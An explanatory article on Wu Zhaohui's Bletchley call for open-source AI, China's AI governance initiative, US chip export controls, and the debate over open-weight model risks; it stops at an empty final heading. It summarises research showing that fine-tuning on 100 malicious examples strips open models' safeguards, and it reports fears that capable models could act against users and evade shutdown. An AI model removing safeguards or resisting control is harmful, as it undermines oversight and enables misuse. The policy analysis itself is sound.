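# Wu Zhaohui's call at Bletchley for open-source AI and shared AI knowledge

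## What did Wu Zhaohui say at Bletchley about open-source AI?

On 1 November 2023, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, said that countries should share their knowledge of artificial intelligence (AI) and release AI technologies to the public under open-source licences, which let anyone use, study, change and share them. He was speaking at the AI Safety Summit, a two-day meeting of governments, companies and researchers that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in England. His remark took up a single sentence and restated a position that Beijing had announced two weeks earlier in its Global AI Governance Initiative. It stood out because the summit was about the dangers of the most capable AI systems, and careless or malicious users can also get anything that is openly released.

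### The summit and the Chinese delegation

Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, opened the first day with a speech that the British government published as *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*. The meeting was about "frontier AI", the summit's term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Donelan named four risk themes for the morning: global safety and security, unpredictable advances, loss of control, and the integration of AI into society.

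Wu and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, both spoke at the opening plenary. Raimondo (2023), in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, announced an American AI Safety Institute and asked every country to help ensure that dangerous AI technologies "do not fall into the wrong hands". She also praised American companies for promising to protect their models "from unauthorized release". Wu's call for open release came in the same session as this call to restrict access to some AI, although no report suggests that either speaker was responding to the other.

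People in Britain disagreed about whether Wu should attend. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that no reasonable person expected China to abide by what was agreed at such a summit, according to the South China Morning Post. Sunak replied in a speech the week before the summit that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power. China had accepted the invitation, but Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) still treated China's attendance as uncertain in October, partly because Washington had just tightened controls on Chinese access to AI technology.

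On the second day, Britain convened what it called a small group of like-minded governments and did not list China among them. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* reports that China's science ministry then said Wu had attended, and Hall and Ray's *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) also places him in the closed leaders' meetings. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies that agreed that day on the importance of working together to test the next generation of models. China did not join them, and the ministry declined to say why. China did sign the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement on AI risk from the first day.

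### The reported sentences

The main source for Wu's words on access to AI is a brief Reuters report by Coulter, Sandle and James. In it, Wu says that states, whether large or small, have "equal rights to develop and use AI". He then calls for "global cooperation to share AI knowledge" and asks countries to "make AI technologies available to the public on open source terms".

ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* quotes the same sentence with small differences. In its version, Wu asks for "global collaboration" and for the technologies to reach the public "under open-source terms". Neither difference changes the meaning, and neither reveals much about Wu's own wording, because the English is a translation. Coulter and colleagues attribute it to an official translation, and NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023), a copy of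 a CNBC story, attributes it to an "official event translation".

Reports of another sentence from the speech differ in their English wording. Wu offered to talk with all sides about AI safety and to help build an international mechanism. Coulter and colleagues describe this mechanism as one "with global participation in governance framework". NDTV adds that the framework "needs wide consensus", while ITPro describes it as already "based on wide consensus". These look like notes taken by people listening to an interpreter. Reuters and ITPro both include "the public", however, so the phrase was very probably in the English that the audience heard. It is less clear whether it was in Wu's Chinese. The corresponding clause of the Initiative, in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, refers only to open-sourcing AI technologies and does not mention the public.

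ITPro also quotes Wu as wanting to "increase the representation and voice of developing countries in global AI governance" and to close the gap in AI and in the capacity to govern it. That sentence does not mention licences or the release of technology, and the open-source sentence names the public as the recipient, which means anyone anywhere. Wu's reported words therefore don't amount to a request for open-source AI on behalf of poorer countries, though readers can easily take them that way, especially because ITPro prints the two sentences side by side in one quotation.

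Coulter and colleagues put the open-source call directly after the one on equal rights. The Initiative uses the same order and discusses developing countries in a separate paragraph at the end. This order also suggests that Wu's call was part of an argument about the equal standing of states. Open-source release may well help developing countries, and Wu may have thought so, but linking his call to that aim is an inference.

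Wu called for both open release and human control of AI in the same speech. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) quotes him as asking for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and for assurance that AI "always remains under human control". Verdict reports that he also asked for trustworthy technologies "that can be monitored and traced". Satariano and Specia, in *Global leaders warn AI could cause 'catastrophic' harm*, report that he described AI as "uncertain, unexplainable" and lacking in transparency. No report has him explaining how open release would fit with testing, tracing and permanent human control.

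### How good is the record?

Most accounts of the speech leave out the sentence on open source. *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, covers the voice of developing countries and the capability gap but not open source. Gale and Xing (2023) also omit the sentence in *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway*, written for the state-owned China Daily. Huanqiu's *首个全球性AI声明*, which relies on Xinhua for its summary of the speech, omits it too. The sentence is also missing from *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation whose chief executive was at the summit, and from the RTHK, NBC DFW and Verdict stories.

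Wu probably did say it, despite these omissions. Reuters and ITPro word the quote differently enough to suggest that two reporters took it down separately. Data Center Dynamics reports Wu as saying that the Chinese government wanted "open platforms", which may be a third account of the same passage. The omissions are better evidence of what Chinese state media chose to emphasize. In the few paragraphs they gave to Wu's message, they covered dialogue, risk management and developing countries.

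The British and American governments published the speeches of Donelan and Raimondo, but no comparable transcript of Wu's has surfaced in Chinese or English, so his words are available only as press quotations. A recording of the opening plenary seems to exist, however. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall and Gordon, 2023) links to a video of it, and if the original sound is audible, the video could show what Wu said in Chinese and in what order.

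Until then, quotations of Wu call for some caution. Henshall and Gordon quote him as saying that "all nations have the right to develop and use artificial intelligence technology". In the Reuters report, the same words are the reporters' paraphrase, and the sentence quoted from Wu is the one about size, scale and equal rights.

### What "open source" leaves undefined

The term "open source" comes from software, where developers release source code, the human-readable text of a program. An AI model involves training code, training data, and weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also releases the code and the training data.

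People disagree about how much of this a developer must release before a model counts as open source. *Open-Source AI* (2025), a Chinese research report, notes considerable disagreement over the definition. According to DW, Chinese models in 2026 are largely open-weight, and leading ones such as DeepSeek, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 come under MIT licences, which are among the most permissive in software. Such a licence gives users great freedom with the files they receive, but it does not oblige the developer to release the training data, which outsiders would need to fully retrace how the model was made.

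Wu named no licence and did not say which components he had in mind. His phrase "AI technologies" could mean programming tools, datasets, small specialised models or the largest general-purpose ones. ITPro's reporter took him to be asking for public access to AI models. Bill Drexel, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, also took him to be defending the open release of models, and told Henshall and Gordon that China benefits from this practice. Both readings are reasonable because the summit was about models, but they are more specific than anything Wu is reported to have said.

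The largest gap in Wu's reported remarks is whether he meant to include frontier AI. According to Huanqiu, the Bletchley Declaration defines this as general-purpose models, and some narrower systems capable of harm, that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the time. If Wu meant to include these, he was asking governments to give everyone the systems they had come to Bletchley to worry about. If he meant only that countries should favour open source where it is safe, hardly anyone at the summit would have objected. The reported words allow either reading, and most of what is debatable about his call depends on which he meant.

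Wu also did not say what should happen when a model proves dangerous. His other sentences suggest one possible answer, which is to test models, sort them by level of risk, and release only those that pass. That would be a coherent policy, but no report has Wu proposing it. The tests would also have to catch dangerous models before release, because a developer cannot call back copies of the weights that other people have already downloaded. Safeguards built into a model offer weak protection once its weights are public. Concordia AI's newsletter describes an experiment from that autumn in which researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara retrained openly released models on only 100 malicious examples. After one hour on a single graphics processor, the models produced harmful content and remained largely useful for ordinary tasks.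 The method worked on Meta's Llama 2 and on the Chinese models InternLM and Baichuan 2, among others.

It is also unclear who was supposed to act. Private companies owned much of frontier AI, and several had executives at the summit. The call for "global cooperation" could mean that governments should require open release, pay for it, or simply not forbid it.

### Wu on openness in Beijing

Two of Wu's speeches in China, one before the summit and one after, help show whether open source was a theme of his own. On 9 June 2023 he gave a keynote at the Beijing Zhiyuan Conference, an annual AI meeting. The Washington think tank CSIS translated a Chinese newspaper's report of the speech as *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*. Wu, who according to the report was also a member of the ministry's Communist Party leadership group,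 talked mainly about the merging of human and machine intelligence and about ChatGPT's effects on industry. He ended by hoping that all parties would "strengthen international cooperation and open sharing". The Chinese for "open sharing" (开放共享) is a general phrase for openness, whereas the Initiative uses the technical term for open source (开源).

He used similar language on 24 March 2024 at the China Development Forum, a government-run conference for foreign and Chinese business leaders and officials. According to the organisers' summary, the China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024), he called for "open and coordinated" international cooperation (开放协同), with joint research and product development. He repeated that AI must always stay under human control and warned that it might surpass people in some fields and threaten humanity's common interests. The summary includes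 the Initiative among the government's achievements but contains nothing about open source.

Both documents are condensed, so Wu may have said more on either occasion. On the available evidence, he habitually spoke of openness between countries but mentioned open source only at Bletchley, where he had come to present the Initiative. His sentence about open source therefore seems to reflect his government's position rather than a personal cause.

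## How did the remarks fit China's case against technology blockades?

Wu's sentence on open source follows the Global AI Governance Initiative almost word for word. In the Initiative, it comes directly before two objections to countries that obstruct the AI development of others. Chinese officials call such obstruction a technology blockade. Their main example is the US export controls on advanced chips, which forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them. In the Initiative's text, open source was therefore part of Beijing's case against those controls, although openly released models can replace only part of what the controls withhold.

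### The paragraph behind the speech

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing meeting on China's overseas investment programme. The fourth of its eleven proposals concerns equality between countries. The table compares Wu's words, as Coulter and colleagues reported them, with that proposal in *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and in the ministry's Chinese text.

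| Wu, as reported in English | Initiative, official English | Initiative, Chinese, with a literal translation |
|---|---|---|
| "mutual respect, equality and mutual benefits" | "mutual respect, equality, and mutual benefit" | 相互尊重、平等互利 (mutual respect, equality and mutual benefit) |
| "regardless of their size and scale" | "regardless of their size, strength, or social system" | 无论大小、强弱，无论社会制度如何 (large or small, strong or weak, whatever their social system) |
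| "equal rights to develop and use AI" | "equal rights to develop and use AI" | 平等发展和利用人工智能的权利 (the right to develop and use AI equally) |
| "call for global cooperation" | "call for global collaboration" | 鼓励全球共同推动 (encourage the whole world to promote together) |
| "share AI knowledge" | "share AI knowledge" | 共享人工智能知识成果 (share the fruits of AI knowledge) |
| "available to the public on open source terms" | "available to the public under open-source terms" | 开源人工智能技术 (open-source AI technologies) |

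The reported version lacks the reference to social systems and a phrase about the "sound development" of AI. Wu, the interpreter or the reporters may have shortened the text.

His other reported sentences also come from the Initiative. In RTHK's report, the remarks on people-centred AI match the first proposal, those on risk-level testing and human control match the fifth, and the one on using AI to prevent risks matches the tenth. RTHK gives the material from the tenth proposal before that from the fifth, so Wu did not simply read the document aloud.

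Wu was stating government policy, which Beijing had also promoted before the summit. China's UN ambassador, Zhang (2023), in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, asked the UN to circulate the Initiative to member states, and the UN issued it two days before the summit. China Daily relayed a state television report that Wu was expected to raise the Initiative at Bletchley, and Xinhua reported afterwards that the delegation had promoted it there.

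The Chinese sentence is milder than the English one. It uses 鼓励, "encourage", where the English has "We call for". Chinese policy documents commonly use 鼓励 for things the state favours without requiring them. The translators probably did not mean to strengthen the open-source clause, since they treated such verbs loosely throughout the document. For example, they rendered a Chinese phrase meaning "we reiterate that countries should" as "We call on all countries". The difference still matters for interpreting Wu's remarks, because his interpreter may have followed the published English regardless of what he said in Chinese. If he said 鼓励, he was only asking countries to favour open source.

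### Two sentences missing from the reports

Immediately after the open-source clause, the Initiative opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. It then opposes creating barriers and disrupting supply chains through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". In the Chinese version, both sentences include the word 恶意 ("maliciously"), which the English omits. The Chinese therefore accuses those who obstruct AI development more harshly than the English does, although its appeal for open source is softer.

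Neither objection appears in the press reports found of Wu's speech. He may still have raised them, since the reports give only a handful of his sentences and most of the reports also omit open source. But there is some reason to suspect he left them out, because NBC DFW's story focused on the technology dispute between China and the US and quotes no attack on "coercive measures". Such an attack, with the US commerce secretary on the same stage, would have suited the story well.

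If Wu did drop the objections, he departed from the usual official emphasis. On the day China announced the Initiative, a spokesperson for its Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarised it in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), keeping the objection to exclusive groups but omitting open source. Chinese officials evidently considered the objection a core point and the open-source call optional.

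### The chip controls and Beijing's reply

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the export controls on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). They restricted China's ability to buy or manufacture certain high-end chips with military uses.

On 17 October 2023, the day before Xi announced the Initiative, the bureau tightened its restrictions on advanced chips (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). The original rule also considered how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so a manufacturer could slow that exchange and still sell a powerful processor to China. The new rule dropped this test and restricted any chip that exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for "performance density", which relates performance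 to the size of the chip. NBC DFW reports that the new rule covered Nvidia's A800 and H800, and that many Chinese developers of generative AI relied on Nvidia's chips. The bureau also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies with a Chinese parent, to stop Chinese firms from buying through foreign subsidiaries.

Washington justified the controls on military grounds. Raimondo said that they kept a "clear focus on military applications", and the bureau argued that advanced AI could speed up military planning and improve electronic warfare. China's commerce ministry responded on 18 October, the day of the Initiative. According to Xinhua's *Beijing opposes US curbs on semiconductors to China* (2023), a spokesperson accused the US of overstretching the concept of national security and of "unilateral bullying", and said that the controls threatened global supply chains. These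 criticisms clearly overlap with the Initiative's language about unilateral measures and supply chains.

But the Initiative was probably not a reply to the previous day's rule, since governments seldom draft a head of state's major proposal overnight and the complaint was already a year old. In October 2022, The Independent quoted the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning as saying that the US abused export controls to "maliciously block and suppress Chinese companies". In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, a column for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Huang finds similar language in a Chinese position paper of November 2022, which denounced "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technological development. He also cites a July 2023 speech to the UN Security Council in which Zhang accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs". In Huang's account, the explicit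 call for open source first appears in the Initiative, which suggests that Beijing added the call to an existing grievance.

The US has since expanded the controls, with some reversals. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025, but the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) then set conditions for licensing some chips to China, including a cap on shipments at half the volume sold for use in the US. In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad still applied, as *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains.

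Chinese companies could still rent time on restricted chips in other countries' data centres, because the chips never entered China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulations' measure of computing capacity, or roughly the output of 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Data centres that already exceeded it have 90 days to get a licence. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American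 Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security describes the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

Morrison Foerster's lawyers say the controls' long-term aim is to limit the computing power that Chinese companies need for frontier AI, "for military and civilian purposes". That aim is broader than the one Raimondo described, and it partly supports China's complaint that the US is obstructing its AI development in general. The broader aim does not show malice, and the security concern may be sincere even if the controls also hold back harmless uses. Xi repeated the complaint in July 2026, before the latest rule. According to AP's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026), he objected to the "overstretching" of national security, as his commerce ministry had in 2023.

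### Self-interest or equal development?

Bill Drexel, an American analyst, told Henshall and Gordon of TIME that he saw two signs of tension in Wu's speech. One was the defence of open release, which Drexel said had long been the norm and had benefited China, though some people in the West were starting to abandon it for fear of misuse. The other was the statement about every nation's right to AI, which he took as an allusion to the chip controls. Drexel did not link the open-source call to chips. That link comes from the Initiative, which puts the equal right, the open-source call and the objections in one paragraph.

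Drexel also said that if Chinese leaders came to believe export controls made it impossible to keep pace, they might push for stricter international safety rules to slow the US down. A government with that strategy would have little reason to promote the open release of AI. Wu's call fits better with a government that still expected to catch up and wanted access to other people's work in the meantime.

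China's own explanation is that openness serves equal development. The order of the Initiative's paragraph implies that if all countries have an equal right to develop AI, they should also have access to the knowledge and tools. Chinese officials did little to spell this out. Ten days after the summit opened, China's ambassador to Britain, Zheng (2023), went through the Initiative's proposals for readers of The Times in *We will work with global community on AI*. He explained the principle of equality as opposition to ideological lines and exclusive groups. He did not mention open source, so his article supports the claim about equality but not the link from equality to openness.

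Huang thinks the Initiative both presented China as a champion of equal access, which appeals to developing countries, and resisted American efforts to slow Chinese AI at a time when China trailed on the most advanced systems. This is the most convincing reading, because a principle can be useful to the government that proclaims it and still benefit others. For example, countries that have no dispute with Washington also gain when a company publishes a good model.

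But the principle had limits at home. According to an editor's note in Huang's column, the call for open-source AI was "particularly awkward" because Chinese regulators had recently banned Hugging Face, a leading website for sharing open models. Beijing could answer by citing the Initiative's second proposal, under which anyone who supplies AI to another country must obey that country's laws. On that view, states should not keep AI from one another, but each may decide what its own citizens can use. This is a much narrower kind of openness than the open-source movement usually means.

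### What open release can and cannot get round

The more model weights leading companies publish, the less US chip controls can deny to China. If an American company trains a model on chips that China cannot buy and keeps the weights on its own servers, it decides who may use the model. If it publishes the weights, a Chinese developer can download and adapt the model without owning those chips. US officials cannot recall the weights once they are published, though they can still refuse a licence for the next shipment of chips.

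Adapting a published model can take very little computing power. The Chinese and American researchers in the Llama 2 experiment, described in Concordia AI's newsletter, needed hardly any because Meta had already done the original training. Companies use the same basic method, further training on a small set of examples, to adapt open models to their own purposes.

American rules have left this route open. The January 2025 licensing scheme controlled the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers do not publish them, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule removed even that control.

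Access to model weights does not remove the need for chips, however. Running a large model takes powerful hardware, and more of it as the number of users grows. Training a new one takes far more. A developer who relies on downloaded weights also has to wait for someone else's next release, and in 2023 OpenAI and Google kept their best models closed. Open release could therefore give China access to models that others had trained, but not the means to train its own at the same scale. Beijing needed chips for that, and the Initiative's objection to supply-chain disruption addressed this need.

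The shortage still matters in 2026, even for Chinese companies with strong models of their own. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI has missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, and the new rule could delay it into 2027.

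Z.AI's delay is also partly due to obstacles to distillation, the technique of training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Chinese developers use it with American models, and *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes it as a way to offset the chip curbs. Distillation depends on continued access to the American models, and The Business Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder. They could not do the same to someone who already had the weights, which is why published weights are so valuable to a country under export controls. Z.AI has meanwhile fallen back on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, which it used to build GLM-5.4, released on 23 November. The company says GLM-5.4's new design lets it match models about three or four times as large.

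## How did his call compare with other attendees' concerns about open models?

Many people at Bletchley worried about the kind of release Wu was calling for. Their main objection was that nobody can take back a dangerous model once its weights are public. Wu's argument was about who gets to use AI, a concern that several Western attendees shared. A Chinese scientist chaired the session where attendees raised this objection to open models, while Britain's deputy prime minister and the American company Meta favoured openness, so the dispute did not divide China from the West.

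### The roundtables

Attendees spent much of the first day in eight closed roundtables. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) briefly summarizes each one. The summaries name only the chairs, so they show what each group concluded but not who argued for it.

The second roundtable, on unpredictable advances in AI, discussed open models the most. The group accepted that such models have benefits "like transparency and enabling research", but concluded that an open model is "impossible to withdraw" if it turns out to have dangerous capabilities. The group found this especially worrying because of the potential for misuse. It asked for an open discussion of the risks and benefits, but not for a ban.

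The group also expected AI systems to keep surprising the people who build them, and noted that models can gain abilities by connecting to other systems, which makes the consequences of a release hard to foresee. This helps explain the worry about open models, because a company that discovers an unexpected danger can change a model on its own servers or cut off access to it, but can't do either for downloaded copies.

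Other roundtables said less about open models. The seventh, on international cooperation, expected many more countries to host frontier AI soon, including open-source models "which can quickly spread". The eighth, on the role of scientists, wanted people to discuss open and closed release "but not too heatedly". It also said that model size matters, which suggests that its members worried less about small models. The same group wanted AI systems to have "non-removable off switches". Such switches would be hard to combine with open weights, since anyone who can modify a model can try to remove them.

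The agenda for the sixth roundtable, on national policy, included approaches to open-source models. The published conclusions do not mention them, so there is no sign that the participants agreed on what governments should do about these models.

### Misuse and loss of control

*AI summit a start but global agreement a distant hope* (Coulter and Sandle, 2023) reports that several attendees told Reuters the risks of open-source AI came up repeatedly behind closed doors. It also describes experts' fears that terrorists could use open models to create chemical weapons, and that open development could lead to a superintelligence beyond human control.

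Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who was to lead a scientific report on AI that came out of the summit, told Reuters that bad actors could get hold of an open model and modify it "for malicious purposes". In his view, developers could not release "these powerful systems" openly and still protect the public. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) also notes that users can remove the guardrails from open-weight models. Because Bengio's objection concerned powerful systems, it does not rule out the open release of weaker ones.

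Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, raised the other fear in a public conversation with Sunak on the second day. He expected open-source AI to approach human-level intelligence "or perhaps exceed it", and said he did not know what to do about it. Even without a malicious user, a very capable model might begin to act against its users' intentions, and nobody would be able to find and shut down every copy.

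In 2023 there was more evidence for the fear of misuse than for the fear of losing control. The first roundtable concluded that models like GPT-4 already made attacks "slightly easier" for unskilled people. The third found that existing models were relatively easy to control and posed no existential risk, but its members could not rule one out for future models. Neither finding was specific to open models. The case against open release therefore depended mostly on what later models would be able to do.

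### Who favoured openness?

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research institution, chaired the second roundtable. In closing remarks that ITPro quotes, he said that his generation of computer scientists had benefited greatly from the open-source operating systems Linux and BSD. With large AI models, he said, people now had to consider "whether the paradigm for open source can continue". He asked how anyone could prevent misuse if models with such large uncertainties were open to everyone.

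Two Chinese attendees took different positions at the same summit. However, Zeng was summarising his group's discussion, so it is unclear how far the views were his own. He also spoke as a scientist, not as a representative of the Chinese government, so his remarks are evidence that Chinese experts shared the worry about open models, but not of a disagreement within the government.

Meta, which had released its Llama 2 model for free, was on the other side. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, places two Meta representatives among the summit's optimists, who thought very highly of AI and considered its downsides relatively mild (*Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Blavatnik School of Government). Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, made this case to scientists, and Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs,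 made it on politics and regulation. LeCun thought the focus on existential risk was misguided and would lead to rules that harmed open-source work, according to *5 Takeaways from the UK's AI Safety Summit* (Wodecki, 2023).

LeCun also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, an open letter from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The signatories admitted that malicious or careless people could misuse open models, but argued that the same was true of proprietary ones. They thought public access and scrutiny make technology safer, because independent researchers can study a model's risks and regulators can monitor it more easily. They also wanted to help new developers enter the field, and feared that hasty regulation would concentrate power.

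Marietje Schaake, who chaired the roundtable on AI's integration into society, signed the letter, as did the digital ministers of France and Taiwan. Taiwan's minister had little reason to support Beijing's diplomacy, so a preference for open AI did not imply support for China's wider position. The signatories also disagreed about how developers should release and manage open models, and the letter, like Wu's sentence, endorses openness without specifying the terms.

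The letter's argument about scrutiny is reasonable but only partly answers the second roundtable's objection. When researchers find a flaw in open-source software, its developers can publish a fix, and users have good reason to install it. But a person who wants to misuse a model has no reason to replace it with a safer version. Scrutiny can therefore help honest users and improve the next release, but it does little about copies already in circulation.

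Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, gave a different reason for openness. He wanted AI to spread globally, including to the developing world, so he saw "a very high bar to restrict open source in any way", he told Politico in an interview quoted by Wodecki. Wu's reported remarks do not link openness to developing countries.

### Access and irreversibility

Wu's call was about access, while Bengio and the second roundtable worried about what people cannot undo after a model is released. Both could be right, since a few companies and countries may well have an unfair degree of control over AI, and publishing a particular model may still do lasting harm.

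Other attendees worried about access without calling for open models. Bruno Le Maire, France's economy minister, told reporters that it would be "a failure for all of us" if one country had all the technology and companies, according to Coulter and Sandle. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reports that Tino Cuéllar, who chaired the seventh roundtable, did not want AI to become "a province in the Global North". In the same reporting session, Angela McLean, Britain's chief scientific adviser, warned against letting power build up in very few hands again.

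Other ways to widen access include training, shared computing power, and cheap use of models that run on a company's servers. A company can offer such a model in many countries and still withdraw it if it proves dangerous. But the company or its government can also use that control to cut off a whole country for other reasons, which is what Beijing objects to when it complains about technology blockades. Once a model's weights are open, nobody can withdraw it for either purpose. This is the main point on which the two concerns conflict, and it is much harder to resolve than a disagreement about whether openness is good in general.

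The delegations' joint statement, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), does not mention open source or model weights. The word "open" appears only once, in a passage about contributing to international discussions "in an open manner". The signatories welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity and close the development gap. This partly matches Wu's remarks on that gap, but it commits nobody to a particular measure. The declaration contains nothing like his statement about equal rights to AI.

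### The misuse evidence in 2026

Attackers now use open models. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI, according to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers use software, originally designed for security testing, that directs AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses. They combine it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to models that run on a company's servers.

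This supports Bengio's warning, but the NCSC blames both open models and illicit access to hosted ones, and published reports do not show how much each contributes. Keeping weights private does not prevent misuse, but it gives the company a chance to find and close the accounts involved, which is impossible when an attacker runs the model on their own computer.

The report also supports the second roundtable's point about connecting models to other systems. Johnson writes that with sophisticated supporting software, even an easily available open model such as China's DeepSeek can become a powerful hacking tool. A developer who tested only the model before publishing it could easily miss this, because others may write the software later.

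So far, AI has made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but it has not created new kinds of attack. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting known weaknesses and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attacks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the agency warned that this might change.

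Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, had predicted something similar. In early autumn he argued that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model with strong hacking abilities, had been public for over a month with little visible effect. He expected "an acceleration" of existing risk rather than a sudden jump. By the end of October, after a run of serious software vulnerabilities, he was less comfortable. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he largely stood by his view but said he was "nervous about it" and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for what was coming. The NCSC's findings fit his prediction better than they fit predictions of disaster, but they cover only a few months, and stronger open models will follow.

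How soon open models catch up with closed ones matters for the argument about irreversibility. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3 performs about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*; Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier put the lag at four to seven months for two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The two organisations ran separate evaluations, so the difference between their figures does not show that the gap has widened.

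By both estimates, defenders have roughly half a year between when a hacking ability first appears in a closed model and when it appears in one that anyone can download. Companies can use this time to find and repair weaknesses, particularly if developers give them early access to the closed model. But many organisations have left known weaknesses unrepaired for much longer than that.

### Release after testing

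A position that addressed both concerns would probably make release conditional on testing. Testers would have to assume that users will remove the safeguards and connect the model to other tools. Someone would also need to decide in advance which results should delay a release, because otherwise a developer under commercial pressure could explain away a bad result.

Wu's call for testing based on risk levels came from the Initiative. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which says developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and names testing as one way to meet it. But the Initiative treats open source and testing in separate proposals, and neither document makes release depend on a test result. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* reports that Meta, the best-known American advocate of open models, joined other American companies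 in a non-binding agreement to let governments test models before public release. China stayed out of the summit's testing agreement, so it had accepted less on this point than Meta had.

Scientists from China and the West have since made a more specific proposal. Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang met with others in London in April 2026. Their joint statement appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They wanted these levels set in a legal agreement because they did not think voluntary promises were enough.

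The scientists considered delays particularly important for frontier open-weight models, whose release is "irreversible". A delay need not be permanent, they added, because it is meant to give people time to assess the risks and fix weaknesses. This is compatible with open release in most cases. It also shows that scientists who share Bengio's objection and those who support open models can agree on a policy, at least when they don't have to negotiate for their governments.

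For biology, the statement recommends that developers filter the most dangerous knowledge out of the training data so that the model does not learn it. The scientists called this one of the few potential protections for open-weight models, but did not expect it to be enough on its own. The case for caution is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity because a released pathogen could cause mass casualties, whereas a company can repair its software after an attack. The statement also describes defences such as screening synthetic DNA orders as undeveloped and uneven across countries.

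The proposal is less helpful on access. It recommends that the leading AI countries, particularly the US and China, develop their own capacity to test frontier models. A country without that capacity would have to trust their judgement about which models its developers may download, and the US and Chinese governments would both have commercial and strategic reasons to favour particular decisions. To respect the equal rights Wu spoke of, the agreement would have to give smaller countries a say in setting the thresholds and state what would end each delay.

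## Has China acted on the position since 2023?

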